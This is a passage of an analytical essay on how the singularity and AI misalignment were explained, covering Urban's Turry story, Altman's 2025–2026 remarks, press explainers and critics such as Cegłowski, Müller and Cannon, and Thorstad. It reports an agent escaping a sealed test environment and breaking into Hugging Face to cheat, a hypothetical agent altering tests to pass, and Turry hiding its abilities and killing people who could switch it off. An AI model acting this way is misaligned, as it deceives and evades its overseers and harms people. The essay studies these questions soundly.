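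Urban also changes what immortality means. In Bostrom's picture the species lasts, which is possible even if every person in it dies of old age. Urban moves on to machines that repair ageing bodies, and near the end he weighs caution against his own wish not to die. To show that ageing might be curable, he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw nothing in biology that makes death inevitable. If Feynman was right, biologists might find a cure without superintelligence, and a superintelligence might not aim to give us one.

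The survey offers little support for the claim that the outcome must be extreme. Urban reports that respondents gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, and 17% to a neutral one. He infers that experts are "pretty sure this will be a huge deal". But the good and bad totals combine mild outcomes with extreme ones. Respondents gave the two extremes a combined 42%, and the most-cited researchers gave them 28%. Urban rightly points out that the question was about human-level AI and that superintelligence would probably matter more. But he later writes that most experts expect an outcome both extreme and permanent, which the survey does not show.

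Urban describes disagreement among experts more carefully than most of the journalists who wrote about Bostrom's book. He describes four camps on timing: those who expect superintelligence soon, those who think it is far off, those like Bostrom who consider both possible, and those like Dreyfus who doubt it will ever come. He also contrasts the optimists of "Confident Corner" with the worriers of "Anxious Avenue", and admits that for every expert who believes Kurzweil, there are probably three who think Kurzweil is way off.

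Urban was surprised that most of Kurzweil's critics agreed his predictions could come true if people reached superintelligence safely. Muehlhauser replied that Bostrom, whom Urban quoted as an example, is himself a futurist, and that most AI scientists would probably say such things obviously can't happen. He also thought Urban had made many of the people worried about superintelligence sound too calm, since some were 65% to 85% confident that it would cause human extinction.

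### Turry, the handwriting robot

Before describing the danger, Urban insists that nobody who warns about AI is talking about a machine that turns malicious, and that evil is a human concept. Muehlhauser thanked him, saying he was tired of clearing up that confusion, even for AI scientists.

Turry is a robot arm that a fifteen-person company is training to handwrite advertising cards. Its goal is to write and test as many cards as it can as quickly as possible, and to keep improving. It photographs each card, compares it with samples and learns from the score. New self-improvement code works better than the engineers expected. When they ask what would help, Turry requests access to casual English, and they break a company rule by connecting it to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth dies within a day. Turry covers the planet with neat stacks of cards that read "We love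 our customers", then sends out probes to do the same elsewhere.

Urban next explains that Turry had already become superintelligent and was hiding it from the engineers. During its hour online, it tricked people into building self-replicating nanobots, which later released a poison gas. Turry killed people because they could switch it off or change its goal, and because their atoms were useful. Urban uses the orthogonality thesis to explain why greater intelligence did not make Turry lose interest in writing notes, and instrumental convergence to explain why such a dull goal led to killing.

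The story is an illustration and can't show how likely such a disaster is. It does give a reason for a machine to harm people it doesn't hate, which Hawking left out when he spoke to the BBC. The story doesn't depend on technology in general speeding up, but it does depend on the fast leap and, in Urban's telling, on nanotechnology. Urban reports an email from Drexler, who coined "gray goo" for runaway nanobots, saying that the idea now "belongs with the zombies". This doesn't refute the story, because Turry's nanobots are under control. A superintelligence might also find less exotic weapons.

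The story's treatment of goals is more open to question. Urban says that an AI's motivation is whatever its makers programmed, and gives satellite navigation as an example. Muehlhauser answered that most AI systems in 2015 weren't goal-directed. As far as he could tell, Apple's Siri mostly followed a long list of rules for responding to different commands. But he expected goals to become more important as systems became more autonomous. Nobody can list in advance what a drone should do in every wind, so its operator gives it a destination and it works out the route. His correction weakens Urban's use of everyday software as evidence, but later systems could still resemble Turry more closely.

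Even a goal-directed system need not be like Turry, which has one goal and no limits on how it pursues that goal. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals at once. His objection doesn't apply to a machine like Turry, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone would build one.

Muehlhauser's complaint about the term "Friendly AI" affects how a reader understands misalignment. Urban called any AI Friendly as long as it had a positive impact, so he wrote that Turry started off Friendly and later "turned Unfriendly". In MIRI's usage, an AI that becomes dangerous as it grows stronger was never Friendly, only too weak to do harm. The problem begins when the machine becomes superintelligent under Urban's definition, but under MIRI's it exists from the first day, when the engineers choose a goal that leaves out everything else people care about. That means the engineers could look for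 it while Turry was still bad at handwriting. Urban partly corrects himself later, writing that Turry didn't switch sides and "just kept doing her thing".

Urban also suspected that developers would give early systems simple goals and plan to fix them later. Muehlhauser feared that changing the goal might not be enough. He compared fixing a system later to asking a security expert to make Microsoft Windows unhackable within three years, when only a system designed for security from the start would have a chance. In 2017 he added a note that researchers disagree about how hard the problem is.

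### Can anyone know what a superintelligence would do?

Early in his second post, Urban writes that "there is no way to know what ASI will do" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) or what the consequences will be for us. He adds that anyone who pretends otherwise doesn't understand what superintelligence means. Yet he later says that a superintelligence would protect itself, gather resources, hide its abilities and escape any confinement, and that almost any AI would be dangerous unless people coded it very carefully.

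The two positions are compatible if the first is only about methods. Urban supports the first by arguing that a chimp can't understand how people build a skyscraper. But a chimp that knew people wanted timber could predict that they would cut down its trees, even if it had never seen a chainsaw. When Urban describes Turry's methods, he imagines it sending signals by shifting its own electrons around, then says that this is only what a human brain can come up with and that Turry would do better. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction between methods and outcomes about Deep Blue.

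Urban's claim that nobody can know the consequences still fails, because human extinction is a consequence. He can predict it only by assuming that the machine has a fixed goal, that this goal gives no weight to human life, and that the machine will take the most efficient route to it. Readers can examine each assumption, but would have no reason to if superintelligence made all prediction hopeless. Urban's remedy, building human values into the machine beforehand, also makes sense only if we can infer something about its behavior from its design.

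### What readers took away

The first post had about 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second appeared, though shares don't measure how many people read to the end. Muehlhauser thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. Organisations that worked on AI risk recommended them despite their flaws. Guan (2015) called them "a perfect primer for the layperson" on FLI's website, and BlueDot Impact included the first post among the audio versions of its course readings. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, repeated Urban's progression from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence.

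The posts still had admirers eleven years later. *Quote of the Day* (2026) compared Urban's predictions to "today's headlines" and quoted his closing line that superintelligence is "the last invention we'll ever make". Good had written that it was the last invention people "need ever make", provided the machine was docile, but Urban's wording would also hold true if the machine killed everyone.

In a Straight Dope message board thread called *Human extinction or immortality in the next 40 years?*, one reader summarized the posts as saying that superintelligence will arrive within 20 to 40 years, quickly pass beyond human understanding, and probably lead to one of the two outcomes in the title. The reader remembered that extinction would come from the machine's pursuit of resources or a goal, not from evil, which is the point Urban most wanted people to understand. But the reader left out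 the camps that doubted the timing and every outcome between the two extremes. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) likewise called the most likely outcomes "startlingly binary".

People on the message board read the same posts very differently. One wrote that the law of accelerating returns is sometimes called the technological singularity. Another, who had enjoyed the article and taken it seriously, thought the risk was that superintelligent AI would get into the wrong hands like any other weapon, although Urban had said that most experts worried much more about its makers losing control. A third called it "a mixture of breathless credulity and crap", partly because Moore's law was ending. This reader also asked where a machine with just enough hardware for human intelligence would get the extra computing power for a sudden leap. Both points are fair objections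 to Urban's timetable, but neither is a reason to think Turry's goal was safe.

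## Sam Altman's "singularity" and how newspapers explained it

Urban wrote about machines that nobody had built. Ten years later, Sam Altman was trying to build them as chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was using the word "singularity" himself. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity, and that December he said we were on the eve of it. Taken literally, the three statements are in reverse order. Altman never defined the word, so journalists had to explain it, and most supplied their own definitions.

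### The essay of June 2025

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" but explains neither term. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In the school of thought that Yudkowsky named "Event Horizon", it is the point beyond which prediction fails. Yet Altman goes on to predict that 2026 will probably bring systems with novel insights, that 2027 may bring robots able to do tasks in the real world, and that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s.

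Altman's main subject is accelerating change driven by AI. He calls technological progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But no point on such an exponential curve is special, so the curve has no event horizon that we could have passed.

Altman also writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence, and he describes several feedback loops. In one, researchers use AI to build better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it differs from an AI updating its own code autonomously. In another, robots build more robots. Only the first loop leads towards Good's intelligence explosion. If every robot built one more robot each year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years without becoming more intelligent.

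Altman proposes first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He defines alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. Feeds are nowhere near superintelligent, so the example shows that an AI can be misaligned without being highly capable. Few of the newspaper articles about Bostrom's book had made this distinction.

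Altman does not say how anyone would solve alignment, or what should happen if superintelligence arrives first. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be. The word "gentle" helps to reassure readers. Gradual change is easier to live through and leaves more time to find faults, but the resulting machines could still have the wrong goals.

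### "In the singularity", July 2026

Altman said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that he recalled superintelligent AI being a distant dream ten years earlier, something colleagues discussed over lunch. So this time he seems to have meant superintelligence by "the singularity". He expected it to be "hugely positive", and the press reports of the interview contain nothing from him about alignment.

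Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covered both stories. It opened by reporting Altman's claim that AI could now improve itself, unleashing progress that might be hard to control, but it quoted no remark in which he mentioned self-improvement or a loss of control. The break-in was evidence of misalignment, because the agent pursued a test score by means its makers had not intended, but it did not show an AI improving itself.

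Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, rejected Altman's claim but blended the ideas in another way. He thought a singularity would require an AI to escape control, set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the agent had not done this, since it was still working on a task people had given it. But Urban's robot Turry was also working on a task from people when it killed everyone. Jackson was more convincing when he said that it matters more whether AI stays aligned with human intentions than whether the singularity has arrived.

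Kurzweil expected a smooth curve, a merger of people with machines, and a future that people could partly foresee. Altman's essay, in which "the merge happens slowly", follows him closely. Quiroz-Gutierrez instead contrasts Altman's gradual singularity with Kurzweil's, describing Kurzweil's as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, which is closer to Vinge's view.

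### "On the eve of the singularity", December 2026

Altman made his next statement on The a16z Show, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an episode released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco, that we are on the eve of the singularity. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation, gives a fuller record.

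In the translation, Altman asks how people are supposed to live through the singularity now that AI makes discoveries so fast. He expects the next models, given enough computing power and some kind of data loop, to invent things that were impossible before, from new chips to perhaps space elevators or nanobots. He says the strangest part so far is how odd time feels. "Singularity" here again mostly means accelerating change. He is less sure about fields such as biology and has no strong intuition about how much progress will slow when an AI has to wait for experiments in the physical world.

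His treatment of alignment had changed more. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he named losing control of alignment and concentration of power as the two main dangers. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that, even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In the 2025 plan, solving alignment cleared the way for superintelligence, but Altman now thought it might not be enough.

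The new argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier definition. If aligned AI does what people collectively want, and people want to stay in charge, then perfectly aligned AI would help them stay in charge. The argument is more convincing if it is about verifying alignment. People who cannot follow what a system is doing cannot confirm that it is aligned, so they would have to take its alignment on trust.

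On the podcast, Altman called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had regretfully come to favour a cap. He was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, but in that answer he did not say what might go wrong. The problem could be misaligned machines, machines that nobody understands, or too much power in one company, and each would need a different remedy.

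### Newsweek's explainer, sentence by sentence

The day after the podcast, Newsweek published an explainer, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Its first sentence quotes Altman's phrase and defines the singularity as a hypothetical turning point where AI "advances so rapidly that it transcends human control and comprehension". This definition makes speed the reason people lose both control and comprehension. But people could lose control of a slowly improving AI if nobody checked its goals, and a rapidly improving one might stay obedient. Because the definition comes straight after the quotation, Altman also appears to be announcing that humanity is about to lose control, when he was asking for limits to prevent that.

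Under the heading "What is The Singularity?", Sanders first defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI becomes able to improve its own intelligence and learn new concepts without human input. These are different abilities. A program can learn chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, but this does not make it better at designing AI.

The next sentence reports speculation that this process could lead to an intelligence explosion in which the AI outpaces people "and develops a need for self-preservation, creating an artificial superintelligence". This treats a motive, self-preservation, as a stage in the growth of intelligence. A machine could be superintelligent and not mind being switched off. Instrumental convergence does give a reason to expect self-protection, but that reason depends on having a goal that being switched off would frustrate, and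 a fairly weak agent could have such a goal. The word "need" also suggests an instinct like hunger, which would somehow have to emerge as the machine became more intelligent. Readers who find that implausible may dismiss the danger, even though Bostrom's argument never relied on an instinct.

Sanders then writes that "the term" is often used as a precursor to the singularity or as a synonym for it, but he has just used three terms and does not make clear which one he means. The difference between a precursor and a synonym also matters, because if self-improvement is only a precursor, it could begin and then stall without any singularity.

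The fourth sentence, that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, is accurate and useful. The fifth comes closest to Altman's meaning, which is that AI is about to surprise us because human intuition lags behind. But it does not fit the opening definition, since people can be surprised by something they still control.

According to the last sentence of the passage, many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close because of limits on computing power, energy and real-world complexity. These limits are reasons to doubt an early intelligence explosion, but they would not make any existing system safer. Readers who have accepted the opening definition will probably also take them as reassurance about control.

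Sanders also changes Altman's proposal. He writes that Altman says governments must limit how intelligent AI becomes. In the translation on 凤凰网, Altman says that society will eventually want a limit, and the November post was addressed to AI laboratories. Newsweek's quotation about "limits" on self-improvement lacks the word "common", which Stanciuc includes. Near the end, Sanders writes that Altman does not expect concerns about the singularity to be permanent, and quotes him as saying "I don't think this has to be a forever limit". In the translation, "this" clearly refers to the limit on AI's intelligence, which Altman said people could relax as they became smarter, perhaps with the help of neural interfaces.

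### Explainers that keep the terms apart

*AGI, ASI, RSI?* (September 2026), from the news site Zeteo, is a glossary of nine terms, including AGI, artificial superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and alignment. It warns that many of them have no agreed definition and that some experts doubt the things they describe are possible. Readers can accept one entry in the numbered list and reject the next, which Newsweek's linked sentences don't allow. The title still presents all nine terms as words for understanding the "AI Apocalypse". The AGI entry also strays from the subject of ability into personhood when it contrasts chatbots with people, who have relationships and make their own decisions.

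In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) test Altman's July remark against two conditions from Vinge, that machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and that it must improve itself repeatedly. They say the term has a precise meaning, although one of Vinge's own four routes needed no intelligent machine. They mainly argue that a language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. That rules out a machine that rewrites itself as it works, but the machine Good described only had to design a better one, which a model with fixed parameters could do.

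They discuss the break-in separately, as a failure of OpenAI's security, and say that the models have no goals of their own. This is a fair reply to anyone who saw the incident as an awakening, but it is less reassuring about misalignment, because an agent can do damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collected replies to Altman and others. In one, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". The journalists and academics who explained the word disagreed about what it meant.

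| Source | What the singularity is | Does it include self-improvement? | Does it include loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, which brings rapid progress | Yes | As a possible result |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses humans | No | No |
| Riemer and Peter | Machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves | Yes | As a result |
| The Week | People cannot keep up with how quickly AI improves itself | Yes | No |
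| Stanciuc | AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it | No | No |
| Sanders | AI advances too rapidly for human control or comprehension | No | Yes |

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Some of these definitions may link ideas that have become partly linked in practice, such as rapid progress and self-improvement. When Vinge wrote in 1993, engineers improved computers with almost no help from AI. By 2026 AI was doing part of the work of AI research, so the pace of AI progress depended partly on AI itself. It is harder to establish how much AI speeds up the work.

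In his 2025 essay, Altman wrote that scientists had told him they were already two or three times more productive than before AI. This is weak evidence about the pace of AI research, because it covers scientists in general and relies on their own estimates. More productive scientists may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

AI can write most of the code without speeding up research very much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 73 days, and even instant coding would only reduce that to 70.

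Riemer and Peter write that AI models generate training data, tune prompts, and write and run code that improves the software around them. But people start each of these training or engineering loops, and a smarter model still requires another training run, with human-curated data and tens of thousands of specialist chips. This is a good reason to doubt that AI already improves itself unaided. It doesn't settle how fast the work goes, since people could start every loop and still finish much sooner with AI's help.

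Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thought that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human help. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei, in an essay of 30 November, gave this as a main reason for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei was expressing a worry about the near future, not reporting a measurement. The pace of progress alone would not show whether self-improvement had begun. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI's help might be just enough to keep progress steady, even though progress would slow if the laboratories stopped using AI.

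The Week quotes Bostrom, who sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. But he says that current AI systems do not keep learning, so working with them is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day at the job.

### What confirmed self-improvement would leave open

Even if researchers confirmed that an intelligence explosion was under way, no one could tell from that alone what the resulting systems were trying to do.

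The two questions depend on different numbers. Suppose every generation of AI designs the next, and each successor has a 99% chance of keeping the goals people intended. If nobody corrects mistakes, those goals have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 generations. With a 99.9% chance at each step, it is about 95%. These figures are the same whether the 50 generations take a century or a month. Speed affects how long people have to examine each generation before it builds another. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore. The wait only helps if the tests run in those two weeks can detect the wrong goals.

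In the translation on 凤凰网, Altman says OpenAI has started publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to show people how quickly the models are getting smarter. Perplexity could help show whether progress is accelerating, but two coding agents with the same perplexity might behave differently when asked to fix billing software. One might repair the program, while the other changes the tests so that they pass.

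## Critics who argued against the blended idea

Critics can object to the singularity story's growth curves, its dates, its superintelligent machines or the goals those machines might have. Most of the best-known critics objected to one or two of these, but some of them drew a conclusion about the whole story.

### Kelly's curve and Allen's brain

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so people living on one would always think a singularity was near. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that he was comparing the future to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is finite but an outsider has trouble seeing past it. He did not mean a point of infinity. Used this way, the word makes a claim about prediction rather than growth, so Kelly's objection does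 not apply.

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves objected to the date in an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' summary in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that programmers could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045. They expected a "complexity brake" instead, because human minds are limited in how well they can understand themselves. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they still supposed that "this kind of singularity might one day occur".

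Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, addressed Allen's argument itself. He argued that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand, so nobody has to understand the brain first. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but developers trained language models on text instead of scanning brains, and they still understand little about how those models work.

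Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* presented the dispute between Allen and Kurzweil as one about when AI would become more intelligent than people, and no longer about what would happen afterwards. But the two could have agreed on a date without knowing what the machines would do.

### Objections about dates

In 2015 Luke Muehlhauser began a list, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, and labelled each reply by the type of disagreement. Six of the nine replies he wrote himself concern timelines, including those to the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni.

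Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is about timing, but the phrase "killer robots" also implies the malice that newspapers had attached to Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser categorized his reply to Ng under both timelines and "malevolence confusion".

Etzioni, who ran a research institute that Allen had founded, argued in 2016 that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. He cited a poll in which most of them said it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that a question about dates cannot show whether experts see a threat. They were right. Etzioni had treated opinions about when superintelligence would arrive as opinions about whether it would be safe, but someone who expects it in 2050 may still fear it.

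In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed seven common errors in predictions about AI. One was assuming that exponential growth will continue. The storage of Apple's iPods, for example, doubled repeatedly and then levelled off because people could already carry all the music they wanted. Another was assuming that a machine that does one task well has the general competence of a person who can do that task. The first point counts against accelerating change, and the second against exaggerated claims that superintelligence is close. Neither makes misalignment less likely. A machine that performs well without a person's understanding may be more likely to miss what its user obviously wanted.

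Brooks also argued that people would meet less intelligent and less hostile machines long before any evil superintelligence, and would adapt as they went. This is a good reason to expect some warning if progress is gradual. The argument does not apply to the case Bostrom feared most, in which a system goes from harmless to superintelligent very quickly.

### Pinker on motives

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that being intelligent is different from wanting something. He described intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and said that evolution happened to give humans a desire for dominance as well, which engineers need not give to a machine.

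Pinker denies that intelligence determines goals, a view close to the orthogonality thesis. This reassures him but alarms Bostrom, because Bostrom adds instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine may seek resources even if it has no desire for power. Pinker's argument works against Musk's demon and the Terminator, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence. Muehlhauser therefore lists Häggström's reply to Pinker under malevolence confusion.

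*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Her reason for reassurance is incompatible with Pinker's, because if he is right that intelligence brings no motives of its own, it brings no good ones either.

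### Cegłowski's twenty-two arguments

In a 2016 talk on superintelligence, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked more of the story than any of these critics. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, by Matthew Graves, paraphrases and answers 22 of his arguments. Half are about whether the idea is correct, and half are about how it looks from outside.

Some of the first eleven arguments concern what a superintelligence could do. One is that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have made one do as he wished. Another is that the Australian army failed to wipe out emus in the 1930s. Graves replied that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat, and that people are easier to persuade than cats. He added that repeated contests favour the side that adapts better, and gave rats as an example.

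Other objections concern the intelligence explosion. One is that an AI might need years of experience to become intelligent, as human children do. Graves answered that a system trained on one year of records from Britain's health service would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of medical experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years handles 100,000 visits, and the health service handles that many in about 3.6 hours. This is a good answer about learning from existing records, but the system would still have to wait for new experiments.

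Cegłowski also doubted that an intelligent machine would be ambitious, citing a brilliant roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. Graves agreed that designers might avoid the disasters Bostrom described by building machines with limited aims. But he expected companies' incentives to favor systems that solve more problems over a perfectly lazy one.

The second eleven arguments treat the story's ideas as a package. One is that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously soon accepts many other bizarre beliefs. MIRI answers that beliefs often cluster because similar principles lead to them, but "they remain distinct beliefs". For example, someone can think that alignment is important and that molecular nanotechnology is impossible.

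Graves then named five beliefs and said that giving up any one would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Two of them are that values and abilities can vary independently, and that self-improvement can produce a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Cegłowski's objections to an intelligence explosion therefore did count against MIRI's worry about misaligned AI, and critics had some reason to attack the ideas together. Graves stated this connection openly rather than blending the ideas.

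### What AI progress has overtaken

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the objections about timing and feasibility more than the others.

| Objection | Idea it concerns | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen: human-level software by 2045 is unlikely without a detailed understanding of the brain | Date of superintelligence | Overtaken, since training produced very capable systems without that understanding |
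| Ng: the danger is too distant to work on | Date of superintelligence | Overtaken, since laboratories already have to contain agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face |
| Etzioni: most experts expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never | Date of superintelligence | Undecided until 2041, but a weak reason to postpone safety work |
| Brooks: skill at one task does not imply general competence | Superintelligence | Partly overtaken, since single models now do many kinds of skilled work |
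| Cegłowski: existing AI does not look like a recipe for self-improvement | Intelligence explosion | Partly overtaken, since AI does some AI research, though people still run the process |
| Brooks: exponential growth can stop | Accelerating change | Still a sound warning |
| Pinker: intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate | Misalignment | Unaffected by gains in ability |

Ng's comparison gave people a reason not to worry yet, but no reason to think a powerful system would do what its makers intended. Graves had already written that starting work early did not depend on smarter-than-human AI being imminent.

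### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The first of Cegłowski's 22 arguments was that people who worry about AI argue from A to B and from B to C, but use B in two different senses. Graves was not aware of any example in Bostrom's work. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the standard case as a whole makes this mistake. They reconstruct it as follows:

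1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it (the "singularity claim").
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept each premise under a suitable interpretation, but deny that the conclusion follows, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first, they take it to mean general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. In the second, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal.

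Müller and Cannon think that if both premises used general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. They reason that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to do that too.

The alternative is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon point out that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo are already superhuman in this sense and threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. They compare the existing programs to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and the dangerous one to a general, who may decide to lose a battle to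 win the war. They argue that a program that can think like the general should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate their argument with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++" and fourteen thoughts it might have. They say that people who warn about AI assume the system could have the first four, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and the idea of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not the other ten, such as the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. To Müller and Cannon, this division seems arbitrary.

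They also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They say that nobody who makes the argument has stated and defended this view. The second is that a machine might recognise the right goal but have no motivation to pursue it. In that case, the argument no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

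### Testing the argument

Häggström replied that all intelligence is instrumental. Suppose a machine built to maximise paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will therefore nearly always keep its original goal, however much it reflects.

He allows exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, discusses such cases. These cases are counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis but not to a weak one, because they depend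 on the machine's surroundings.

Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. He argues that a more intelligent agent should be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If a machine values only winning at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" is false by the machine's own standard, so good reasoning may lead it to reject that claim.

The line between the two lists is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. The first four thoughts follow from the goal of winning and facts about the world, whereas most of the other ten require a second standard of what is good. One exception is the thought that world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights. A superintelligence would surely know this, but it could know it without caring, just as a successful swindler understands honesty without being honest. A defender can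 therefore define intelligence in both premises as the ability to predict and plan across the whole world, which makes the argument valid again.

This defence assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal, and Häggström admits some circularity here. He also concedes that the argument for existential risk would fail under a strong form of moral realism, in which objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical of this view but cannot rule it out, so he counts the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it. Such a morality might not favour people. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure.

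*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* makes a related objection that openly depends on moral realism, which its author considers about 85% likely to be true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a more modest criticism that does not require moral realism. It distinguishes the claim that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible from the claim that all combinations are about equally likely. Häggström's paperclip machine supports only the first claim. How likely developers are to produce systems with dangerous goals depends on how they train them, so philosophers cannot determine it by analysing the word "intelligence".

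Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They do not claim to have shown that AI is safe, and they add that existential risk is worth investigating because they may be mistaken. Their first premise, which they call the singularity claim, does not mention a feedback loop. Their objection would be equally good or bad if engineers built a superintelligence by hand over two hundred years.

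### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

David Thorstad has argued against the singularity hypothesis, separately from his doubts about instrumental convergence. He defines the hypothesis as sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in machine intelligence, at least until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote him as saying that such extraordinary claims require "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

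Thorstad gives reasons to think that k, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, will be below 1 or will fall below it. He says that hardware is improving more slowly as smaller and denser transistors become harder to make, and that researchers have to put in more effort for each advance. He also expects resource shortages and the laws of physics to slow any route to better AI.

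However, the evidence on research productivity comes mostly from periods when people did the research. If laboratories can run millions of AI researchers, total progress might speed up for a while even though each idea takes more work. The resulting systems could fall far short of Thorstad's comparison with mice and still be beyond anyone's control. If he is right, one fast route to superintelligence won't work, but engineers could still get there slowly, and a system at any level of ability could still have the wrong goals. Because Thorstad criticises the intelligence explosion and power-seeking in separate papers, a reader can accept either criticism without the other.

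### Shared people and a shared past

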